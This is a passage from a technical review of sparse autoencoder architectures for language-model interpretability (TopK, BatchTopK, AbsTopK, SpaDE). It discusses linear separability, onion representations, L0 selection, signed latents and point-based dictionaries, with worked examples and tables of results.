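TopK can also explain most of a cluster's variance with k smaller than the cluster's dimension. For a round two-dimensional cluster centred on c, with four atoms pointing right, left, up and down, TopK with k = 1 keeps whichever coordinate is larger in absolute value, which explains 82 percent of the variance on average. By the same reasoning, a single 126-dimensional cluster could be reconstructed with less than 20 percent error using about 40 active latents. The SAEs in the experiment had the harder task of representing five clusters with different centres, and training may also have missed the best dictionary. Still, no single k would suit all five clusters equally well.

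Hindupur and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small transformer that they trained on sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar. They treated each part of speech as a concept and found that TopK needed a different k for each one to bring its error below 5 percent.

### From two dimensions to hundreds

Language models have activations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there a cluster is much less likely to end up surrounded. The classic result on this is Cover's theorem, from 1965. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) set it out in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*. Of the 2^P ways to divide P points in N dimensions into two groups, a flat boundary through the origin can produce

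2 · [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A boundary that needn't pass through the origin counts as one extra dimension. For six points in a plane, this gives 32 of the 64 possible divisions. In five dimensions it gives all 64, so a flat boundary can cut off any one of the six points. When P and N are large, almost all divisions are possible while P is below 2N, and almost none above it.

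Concepts are more like clusters than points, which makes them harder to separate. Chung and colleagues show that replacing each point with an infinite flat sheet of dimension D lowers the limit from 2N to 2N/(1 + 2D). The limit for clusters of finite size falls between these two values, so with N = 768 dimensions and D = 10, it is between about 73 and 1,536 clusters.

These figures assume that each cluster is assigned to one of the two groups at random. Separating one concept from many, as a latent does, is easier, and for points or small clusters this raises the limit considerably. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) covers the extreme case of separating a single point from the rest, and argues that in high dimensions this is very likely to be possible for every point, even in a large random set.

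Six clusters placed at random in a language model's activation space would therefore almost certainly be linearly separable, and the ceiling of 0.5 would disappear. But Cover's formula requires the points to be in general position, which roughly means that they have no special alignments. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer divisions are possible without this condition. For example, if three concepts lie on one line, the middle one can't be linearly separated from the other two, however many dimensions the space has. The two-dimensional result applies to a real network only if the network arranges some of its concepts in this way.

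Direct tests mostly find concepts that a flat boundary can separate. *RAPTOR* (2026), which trained linear classifiers on model activations, checked 28 layers on each of six data sets. In 152 of the 168 cases, a flat boundary divided the training examples without error. But the study was about training with few examples, and Cover's theorem predicts that a few points in many dimensions will be separable under almost any labels.

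The evidence on the other side is also indirect. In the artificial-grammar experiment, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had lower F1 scores for some parts of speech than for others, which Hindupur and colleagues attribute to differences in linear separability. But a latent's F1 can also be low because training put the boundary in the wrong place, as happened with the six clusters. A linear classifier trained on labelled activations would be a better test of linear separability.

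Some language models arrange weekdays in a circle, which Hindupur and colleagues also cite as evidence of nonlinear separability. But a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others, so a ReLU latent could still isolate Tuesday. A curved arrangement causes other problems for an SAE, but it does not by itself make the individual values linearly inseparable.

### Onion representations

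A clearer counterexample is a network that stores information in the size of a vector instead of its direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector, the hidden state. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, and even the smallest got 95 percent of sequences completely right.

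The smallest networks gave each token one direction, whatever its position, and marked the position by the vector's length. If the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence "a, c, c" becomes 1 · a + 0.11 · c, where a and c are the tokens' directions. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest amount, subtracts that position's contribution, and does the same for the next position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels it layer by layer.

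Now consider the concept "the third token is c", and write each hidden state as the amounts of a and c:

- "a, a, a" is (1.11, 0)
- "a, a, c" is (1.10, 0.01)
- "c, a, a" is (0.11, 1)

The two amounts always sum to 1.11, so all three points lie on one line, with the only sequence that has the concept in the middle. Any half-space that contains it also contains at least one of the others, so no ReLU or JumpReLU latent can isolate this concept, and adding dimensions would not help. A TopK wedge with its tip at the origin could isolate it, but would have to distinguish directions about half a degree apart.

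Csordás and colleagues tested this account by editing hidden states to change a stored token, then checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. For two of the edits, they assumed linear storage, with a separate subspace for either each position or each pair of neighbouring tokens. For the onion edit, they added the difference between two token vectors, scaled according to the position. The table gives the share of edits that worked, by size of the hidden state.

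| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion edit worked. On the 64-number network, classifiers that read the whole sequence from the hidden state at once also failed, including nonlinear ones, while those that decoded one token at a time and removed it before decoding the next succeeded. The onion edit also worked on the large networks, which had a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation. The failure of the linear edits on the small networks is stronger evidence.

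The networks switched to linear storage once they had enough room, so large models might not need onion representations. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models also have far more to store than they have dimensions, so the same pressure may exist there, but they didn't test a transformer. Two years later, the survey by Lee and colleagues still listed the GRU as the only example of this kind of representation. Onion representations show that a network can learn concepts that no flat boundary isolates, but we don't know how common such concepts are in language models.

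### BatchTopK

The fixed number of latents is easier to relax than the flat boundary. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs during training. Suppose k = 2 and the batch has two inputs, with pre-activations (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) and (3, 2, 1.5). TopK would keep two from each input, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six, which are 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.9. The first input therefore gets one latent and the second gets three.

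According to Lubana and colleagues, TopK corresponds to a separate penalty weight λ for each input, adjusted so that exactly k latents are active, whereas BatchTopK has one λ for the whole batch. With BatchTopK, an input can therefore have more than k active latents if they are large enough.

After training, an input's code should not depend on which other inputs are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest value that BatchTopK keeps in each of several batches, and use the result as a single threshold for all latents. The encoder is then a JumpReLU, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also explains. BatchTopK therefore drops TopK's assumption that every input activates the same number of latents, but takes on JumpReLU's assumption that receptive fields are half-spaces.

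Bussmann and colleagues compared the designs on activations from the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with average L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, but on Gemma it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only when the average L0 was 16. The number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

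This range suggests that a fixed k is a poor fit for language models. But it is not a direct count of the concepts in each input, because a single threshold also turns on more latents when the activation vector is longer. Bussmann and colleagues measured reconstruction and did not test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

### Setting L0 wrongly

BatchTopK still requires the researcher to choose the average number of latents active per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this number has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with a different one learns the wrong atoms. Many papers instead treat it as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction.

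Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from five perpendicular directions, of which two were present on average. The first direction tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the atoms for the other four directions each picked up some of the first. When they made the correlations negative, these atoms picked up a negative amount of it instead.

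If only one latent can be on, training can favor an atom that mixes two concepts over one that matches a single concept. Suppose concepts A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each appears with magnitude 1, and half of the inputs with B also contain A. The correct atom for B leaves an average squared error of 0.5 on the inputs with B, because it misses A whenever A is present. Tilting the atom to (0.53, 0.85) reduces the error to 0.19, although the latent then represents a mixture of A and B.

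The same thing happened with 50 directions, about 11 of them present at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct atoms had 4.88, so a researcher who compared them by reconstruction error would discard the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it.

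Too high an L0 also produced mixed atoms but left many correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every atom. An SAE whose L0 started too high and was then lowered to the right value still learned the correct directions, but one whose L0 started too low never fully recovered.

In a real model nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms, which should rise when the same directions are mixed into different atoms. In the 50-direction data, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect known concepts also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

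Bussmann and colleagues compared designs on layer 12 of Gemma at L0 values of 16 to 64, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best value for BatchTopK on that layer is near 200. If that estimate is right, the case for BatchTopK on Gemma is weaker, because better reconstruction at such low L0 values may partly come from mixing correlated concepts.

The cosine measure relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular, as the LRH states, so it could mislead if related concepts have similar directions. On one Gemma layer, it barely changed over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider it better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one.

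The best L0 may differ between latents. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK applies the same one to all, which they suggest is part of the reason JumpReLU's latents detected known concepts much better than BatchTopK's when L0 was high.

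## AbsTopK: whether a concept can have a negative side

None of the encoders discussed so far can output a negative latent, so the decoder can add an atom but never subtract it. Geometrically, each concept is a ray from zero. This suits a concept such as Arabic script, which a text either contains or doesn't. It is a poor fit for male and female, or praise and blame, if a network stores each pair as opposite ends of one line.

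### Splitting a two-sided concept

Suppose that, in a text about a monarch, a network uses one direction to encode whether the next word should be "king" or "queen", with positive values for "king" and negative values for "queen". An SAE atom d along that direction can represent "king" but not "queen", because the code doesn't allow negative amounts of d. Zhu and colleagues argue that the SAE must then either learn a second atom close to −d or lose one side of the concept. If it learns both atoms, the code doesn't show that they are related.

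Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. AbsTopK follows from their proximal derivation when negative entries are allowed. For the earlier pre-activations (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, −0.8) with k = 2, TopK gives (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0). AbsTopK gives (0.9, 0, 0, −0.8), so the decoder subtracts 0.8 times the fourth atom.

TopK could do the same with a fifth latent that has the fourth's weights and atom with their signs reversed. The pre-activations would be (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, −0.8, 0.8), and TopK would keep 0.9 and 0.8. An AbsTopK SAE with N latents is exactly equivalent to a TopK SAE with 2N latents in which every latent is paired with a sign-reversed copy. AbsTopK needs half as many latents, but it assumes that the two directions in each pair belong to one concept.

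A contrast needs either one atom or two, depending on where zero is. If 60 percent of inputs sit at "male" and 40 percent at "female", the SAE can place its offset at "male" and use one atom that points towards "female". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that for data on a single line, with non-negative codes and a small L1 penalty, the best offset is the median. If more than half of the data sit at one end of the line, the median is at that end and one latent is enough. Otherwise the best SAE has two latents with opposite atoms. This includes the case where the contrast is absent from most inputs and zero is in the middle.

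Trained SAEs contain such pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are on for more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most of those on for more than 30 percent had a partner with nearly opposite encoder weights and a nearly opposite atom. When they removed the directions of these frequent latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no frequent latents, so the pairs reflect something in the activations. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear when the SAE uses a signed code like AbsTopK.

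But the two sides of a pair are not always opposites in meaning. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may track whichever topic is current, in which case neither side has a fixed meaning.

### The tests in favour of AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels, but at equal width it has twice as many directions to use.

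The AbsTopK paper includes a case study in which a model processed pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used "man" and the other "woman". One AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A signed latent can therefore capture a real contrast, but we can't tell from a single example how often that happens.

Six of the paper's seven probing and steering tasks come from SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. Comparing methods on these six tasks at eight layers gives 48 comparisons. AbsTopK scored highest in 40, tied in one and lost seven. Its losses included comparisons on RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single fact about an entity without changing others, and on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a known concept.

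AbsTopK's most consistent gains were in spurious correlation removal (SCR). This test starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which all professors are men and all nurses are women. The researchers set selected latents to zero and measure how much of the lost accuracy the classifier recovers on balanced data. AbsTopK beat the next-best design on all eight layers, by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. On layer 18 of Qwen3, it scored 0.35, against 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK. AbsTopK may do better because zeroing a signed gender latent removes both "male" and "female", while a non-negative SAE might need to zero two latents.

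The last comparison was with difference-in-means, a supervised method. It uses the difference between the average activations of inputs that have a concept and inputs that lack it as the concept's direction. Earlier work had found it better than SAEs for steering. Zhu and colleagues used each method to make models safer. They measured safety with HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, and any loss of general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Higher scores are better on both.

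| Model and layer | Test | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
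| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK roughly matches difference-in-means without needing labels. It also preserves more general knowledge than the other two SAEs, most clearly on Gemma. However, this test steers the model in only one direction, towards safer answers, and a non-negative latent can do that too. The scores suggest that AbsTopK found slightly better directions for steering, but they don't show that the concept behind them has two sides.

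### Opposite directions without opposite meanings

Many concepts, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, have no obvious opposite. A network may still use the direction opposite to such a concept's to represent something unrelated. Elhage and colleagues found that their tiny networks sometimes stored two concepts in exactly opposite directions, an arrangement they call a digon. These concepts were artificial inputs that stood for nothing, so they could not have been opposites in meaning.

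Suppose a network stores the amounts a and b of two concepts in a single number, x = a − b. It reads the first concept as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x). If only the first is present, in the amount 1, then x = 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, both correct. If both are present in equal amounts, they cancel and both readings are 0. This error matters little for concepts that rarely occur together.

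A signed latent reconstructs x perfectly with one atom, taking a positive value for the first concept and a negative value for the second. A researcher interpreting the latent will then look for a contrast between the concepts that doesn't exist. Two non-negative latents would match how this network reads x.

A non-negative SAE can also fail here. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network that stored two concepts in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE learned only one atom for both. That atom's latent was on for every sample with the first concept and for none with the second. The scoring method ignored the sign when comparing directions, so it counted both concepts as recovered.

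Exact opposites are the easiest concepts to merge, but not the only ones. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) calculated the loss from merging two equally common concepts that never occur together. When the cosine c between their directions is zero or negative, the best shared atom loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites, a quarter at 120 degrees and half for perpendicular directions. An SAE that is short of latents may merge concepts despite such losses.

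### Do the two sides of a latent mean opposite things?

Wieciech and colleagues tested this on the language models Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Their own SAE also has signed latents, but it learns a threshold for each side instead of fixing k. They sampled 150 latents that were active on both sides and collected 12 text passages for each side. Two language models then described the two sides and classified how they were related, without being told which method had produced the latent.

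The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 latents and found a coherent opposition between the two sides in only two of them, or 1.5 percent. One of the two had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other. The judges called the two sides unrelated in 64 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for sides drawn at random from different latents. For AbsTopK, the share called unrelated was 59 percent, from a sample of 30.

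The audit probably missed some real contrasts. The two judges agreed only moderately, and for just 36 percent of the latents could both of them at least partly interpret both sides. As a check, the researchers split passages from the same side into two groups, and the judges recognised the groups as related only 75 percent of the time. Still, the audit would have missed a large number of true opposites only if they were far harder to recognise than these same-side groups.

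The audit also weakens the case that non-negative codes split concepts. The researchers examined 30 pairs of latents with nearly opposite atoms from a Gated SAE, a non-negative design that computes separately whether a latent is active and how large its activation is. The judges called 63 percent of these pairs unrelated. Many opposite atoms in ordinary SAEs may therefore represent separate concepts that should have separate latents.

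Wieciech and colleagues' other results suggest that signed codes are useful mainly because they need fewer latents. On artificial data with 128 two-sided concepts, their SAE with 128 latents reconstructed activations as well as a Gated SAE with 256. On the two language models, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as, or better than, a Gated SAE twice its width. In four of the six places they examined, nearly every AbsTopK latent was active on both sides. If few of those latents represent real opposites, most of them use their second side for something else.

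One experiment, however, suggests that a concept can have a negative side. The researchers set a latent to strongly positive and strongly negative values and compared the effects on the model's next-token predictions. A score of 1 meant the effects were exactly opposite. Their own latents averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Random directions scored below −0.35, because pushing either way disrupted the predictions similarly.

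This shows that the two sides have opposite effects, but two unrelated concepts could produce the same result. The experiment used texts where the latent was already active. If the latent is positive, a larger positive value strengthens the positive side's concept, while a negative value removes that concept and adds the other. The effects on the first concept are therefore opposite, whatever the second concept is.

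### A second comparison with TopK

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared AbsTopK with TopK under identical training. They first used activations generated from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, with positive and negative amounts equally likely. On this data, where concepts really do have two sides, AbsTopK had a reconstruction error of 0.318, compared with 0.447 for TopK. Its atoms also matched more closely across separate training runs, with an average cosine of 0.94 instead of 0.61.

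On real activations, AbsTopK reconstructed slightly worse than TopK. The error rose from 0.166 to 0.177 on the language model Pythia-160M and from 0.217 to 0.235 on the image model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain why this result conflicts with Zhu and colleagues'. AbsTopK also scored lower on SCR (0.330 against 0.381), which had been its most consistent advantage in the earlier tests. Nelson and colleagues note that SCR may favour TopK, because a zero in TopK clearly means that a concept is absent.

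The higher error must come from the encoder or the training. Every non-negative code is also a valid signed code, so for any given dictionary an exact search would do at least as well with signs allowed. Possibly, interference from other concepts makes some pre-activations strongly negative. TopK discards these, while AbsTopK may use some of its k places for them.

AbsTopK's atoms were still more consistent between runs on both real models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.87 instead of 0.81 on Pythia. But consistency doesn't show that a latent represents one concept, because two runs could merge the same pair of unrelated concepts.

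### What would decide between signed and unsigned codes

Reconstruction can't settle the question either, because a real contrast and two unrelated concepts can produce the same activations. Researchers would have to start from labelled contrasts, such as texts about men, about women and about neither. If the average activations for men and women lie in opposite directions from the average for neither, one signed latent can represent both. If the two directions are perpendicular, one signed latent would lose half of their squared length, and two non-negative latents would be better.

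Even if two concepts had exactly opposite directions, that wouldn't show whether the network reads them separately or as one signed quantity. A test could start from texts with neither concept, add some of the "male" direction to the network's activations, and measure later neurons that respond to "female". If the network reads the two separately, as in the toy example, the reading for "female" is already zero and stays there. If it reads one signed quantity, the neurons' response should fall below its neutral level. A drop across many contrasts would support signed codes, though only for the concepts that show it. The audit suggests that these are a minority, so an SAE that could learn which latents need a negative side would fit better than one that allows it for all or none.

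## SpaDE: concepts as regions around prototype points

Every latent discussed so far measures how much of a direction an activation contains. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), whose latents instead measure how close an activation is to a point. They reversed their argument about receptive fields, starting from two properties they think concepts have and deriving the encoder from them.

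The first property is that some concepts need a curved boundary to separate them from others. The paper's examples are onion representations, weekdays on a circle and categories in a hierarchy. The second is that concepts differ in dimension: language models seem to represent truth along one line, weekdays in a plane and refusal along several axes. The evidence for the second property is better, because two of the examples for the first are weak: a straight line can separate each weekday on a circle from the others, and onion representations come from small recurrent networks.

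### From two properties to an encoder

Curved boundaries require flexible receptive fields, which SpaDE gets in two ways. Its latents compete, as in TopK, so whether one is on depends on the others. Its encoder also uses an activation's distance to a learned point, called a prototype, instead of a dot product. Dot products emphasise the activation's direction, while distances also reflect its length.

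Concepts differ in dimension and so need different numbers of active latents. The set Q of permitted codes must therefore include codes with few nonzero entries and codes with many. Hindupur and colleagues chose the probability simplex, the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. For three latents, this set is a triangle, with one latent active at each corner, two along each edge and three in the interior. They present the simplex as one possible way to meet the requirements.

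The projection onto this set is called sparsemax, and the encoder is

sᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖²

z = sparsemax(−βs)

where wᵢ is the prototype of latent i and β is a scale that SpaDE learns during training. Written out for a single latent, the projection is

zᵢ = max(0, β(t − sᵢ))

The cut-off t takes whatever value makes the entries sum to one.

Suppose the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5, and β is 1. If all three latents were on, t would be 1 and the third entry would be −0.5, but entries can't be negative. With only the latents for the two nearest prototypes on, (t − 0.1) + (t − 0.4) = 1, so t is 0.75 and the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0).

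The number of active latents depends on how many prototypes are about as close to the input as the nearest one. A latent can be on only if its squared distance exceeds the smallest one by less than 1/β. With β still at 1, squared distances of 0.1, 1.4 and 1.5 turn on one latent, while 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 turn on all three. Changing β also changes how many latents are on. For the original distances, a β of 4 gives the code (1, 0, 0), and a β of 0.25 gives (0.475, 0.4, 0.125).

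### Where a SpaDE latent is on

In the earlier example of concepts at −3, 1 and 3 on a line, no ReLU latent could isolate the concept at 1. SpaDE can isolate it because its latents depend on distances to prototypes. With a prototype at each concept and β = 1, the latent for the middle concept is on only between −1.125 and 2.25.

The other two receptive fields have no outer limit. The latent for −3 is on everywhere below −0.875, and the latent for 3 is on everywhere above 1.75. Hindupur and colleagues describe SpaDE's receptive fields as local, but a receptive field is bounded only if other prototypes surround its own. Because the code must sum to one, at least one latent is on for every activation, even an activation far from all the prototypes. A researcher who reads the active latents as concepts could therefore mistake an unusual input for an example of the nearest concept.

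The boundaries consist of flat pieces. Every squared distance contains the term ‖x‖², which cancels when one subtracts the distances from the cut-off. As long as the same latents stay on, each entry of the code is therefore a linear function of x, with the weight vector

2β(wᵢ − average of the active prototypes)

Hindupur and colleagues describe SpaDE as a ReLU SAE that adapts to each region of activation space. Many flat pieces can approximate a curved boundary.

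As β increases, the receptive fields overlap less, until each latent is on only for activations closer to its prototype than to any other. SpaDE then assigns activations to clusters as the k-means algorithm does.

### Atoms as points

An L1 penalty would do nothing in SpaDE, because the entries of every code sum to one. Hindupur and colleagues use a different penalty, taken from an earlier dictionary-learning method called K-Deep Simplex:

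λ · (z₁s₁ + z₂s₂ + … + z_p s_p)

It weights each squared distance by the latent's value, so training pulls prototypes towards the activations that use them.

The decoder still computes Dz, but the result is now a weighted average of the atoms. If the first two atoms are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the code (0.65, 0.35, 0) gives the reconstruction (1.3, 0.35), which lies on the line segment between those atoms. Every reconstruction lies in the convex hull of the atoms.

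An atom in SpaDE is a location, whereas an atom in an ordinary SAE is a direction. Doubling the length of an ordinary SAE's atom and halving its latent leaves the reconstruction the same, but moving a SpaDE atom twice as far from the origin makes it a different atom. When only one SpaDE latent is active, its value is always 1, so it can't increase to represent more of a concept. To represent a concept that varies in strength, SpaDE needs atoms at both ends of the range.

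Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, formalise this contrast. Both kinds of dictionary minimise the same reconstruction loss plus a sparsity term. If concepts are directions, atoms have length one and the code can be any non-negative vector, so the possible reconstructions form an unbounded cone. If concepts are points, atoms can lie anywhere but the code must also sum to one, so the reconstructions stay within a bounded region.

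Archetypal SAEs lie between the two. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations but leaves the underlying SAE's sparse code unchanged. Atoms therefore start out as locations in the data, but the decoder uses them as directions.

| Method | Atoms | Code | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Any direction | Non-negative | Cone |
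| Archetypal SAE | Averages of activations | Non-negative | Cone |
| SpaDE | Any point | Non-negative, sums to one | Convex hull of the atoms |
| Archetypal analysis (1994) | Averages of activations | Non-negative, sums to one | Convex hull of the atoms, inside that of the data |

Fel and colleagues designed archetypal SAEs to make dictionaries more stable across training runs, not to give a new account of concepts. When they trained TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2 with different random seeds and matched up the atoms as well as possible, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms was only about 0.5. Tying atoms to the data made the dictionaries much more consistent. A relaxed version, which lets atoms move slightly outside the convex hull of the data, also reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs.

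### When several concepts are present

Points are a natural choice if each activation has one main concept, but they are harder to use if concepts add. Suppose every activation is the sum of one of ten animal vectors and one of seven colour vectors, all of length one and perpendicular to each other. An ordinary SAE needs 17 atoms. SpaDE could place an atom at each of the 70 combinations, but then no atom would stand for "rabbit" or "brown" by itself.

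SpaDE could also represent the activations with 17 atoms, each twice as long as the original vector. A brown rabbit would be half of the doubled "rabbit" plus half of the doubled "brown". But if the prototypes are in the same places as the atoms, each has a squared distance of 2 from the activations that use it, compared with 0 when the atoms are the 70 combinations. The distance penalty therefore favours the 70-atom dictionary.

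This helps reconcile two theoretical results that seem to conflict. Hindupur and colleagues prove that weighted averages can represent any data set built from non-negative amounts of atoms, after rescaling and with at most one extra atom at zero to take up unused weight. Bhalla and colleagues prove that atoms placed on the data cannot approximate the separate concepts. In their theorem, two concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces, the second always contributes a vector of at least length δ, and every atom lies within ε of the data. Every atom is then at least δ − ε from any value of the first concept. In the example, δ is 1, so an atom within 0.1 of the data is at least 0.9 from every pure animal vector.

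Bhalla and colleagues conclude that point-based SAEs are unsuitable for recovering concepts that add. This conclusion follows if the atoms stay close to the data, which SpaDE's penalty encourages but does not guarantee.

### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Concepts can be points and still add if the atoms are divided into groups. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that an activation is a sum of weighted averages, each taken over the atoms in one of a few active groups. A brown rabbit would be a point among the animals plus a point among the colours, and 17 atoms would be enough. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, the set of all vectors obtained by adding one point from each of several sets. SpaDE's decoder corresponds to the case of a single group.

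Their main theoretical argument comes from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up these outputs. The result is a sum of weighted averages, as the hypothesis requires. But the averaged vectors change with every input, whereas the hypothesis requires one set of atoms for all inputs. The transformer also adds the result to the existing activation and processes it further, so the argument makes the hypothesis plausible for one step of the computation but not for the whole activation.

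The evidence from DINOv2 is also suggestive at best. With about ten atoms per image, archetypal analysis matched the reconstruction error of an SAE with 32,000 atoms, but the SAE had to use the same atoms for every image. The patches of a single image vary along only a few directions, so an ordinary linear method fitted to each image might do equally well.

Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between two activations quickly leave the region where activations occur, while paths made of short steps between neighbouring activations stay close to it. They count this in favour of the hypothesis. But a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The finding fits the hypothesis only if the activations fill just part of the set, or if different activations use different groups. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary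 and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer generally don't determine the groups. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between such decompositions.

The hypothesis predicts that steering an activation towards a concept's prototype point will help only until the activation reaches it, and that pushing further will make things worse. Earlier studies found that strong steering stops helping or makes things worse. This is weak support, because even if concepts are directions, a very large push could produce an activation unlike any the network has processed.

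### Results on clusters, a grammar and images

Hindupur and colleagues tested SpaDE on the two sets of artificial clusters described earlier. On the six clusters in a plane, where SpaDE's best latents had reached an F1 of 1, they also compared the full codes of different points. ReLU and JumpReLU gave three of the clusters such similar codes that a clustering algorithm merged them. With SpaDE's codes, the algorithm kept all six apart but split one in two.

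On the five clusters of different dimension, SpaDE adapted its number of active latents to each cluster, and at one setting the number nearly matched the cluster's dimension. This is roughly what we would expect, because it can take d + 1 atoms to reach every point of a d-dimensional region with weighted averages. SpaDE's latents for different clusters did not fire together, even at dense settings where the latents of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did.

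These clusters suit SpaDE well. The six in the plane are round, and even the closest two centres are more than eleven standard deviations apart, so k-means would separate them easily. The experiment confirms that SpaDE finds concepts when they are arranged the way the method assumes, but it isn't evidence that networks arrange them this way.

The two-layer transformer trained on the artificial grammar is a more realistic test, because training determined the arrangement of its activations. The parts of speech seemed to form clusters in these 128-dimensional activations, and the SAEs had 256 latents. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 score of 1, higher than the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents. Every other design had latents that fired together across different parts of speech.

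Tuning did not favour SpaDE in this comparison, because the researchers reported the best results from a range of settings for the other designs but reused SpaDE's penalty weight from the cluster experiments. SpaDE also distinguished more sharply between occurrences of the same part of speech at different positions in a sentence. This detail could be useful if the network uses position in the same way, but otherwise it could be a sign that SpaDE's latents are too specialised.

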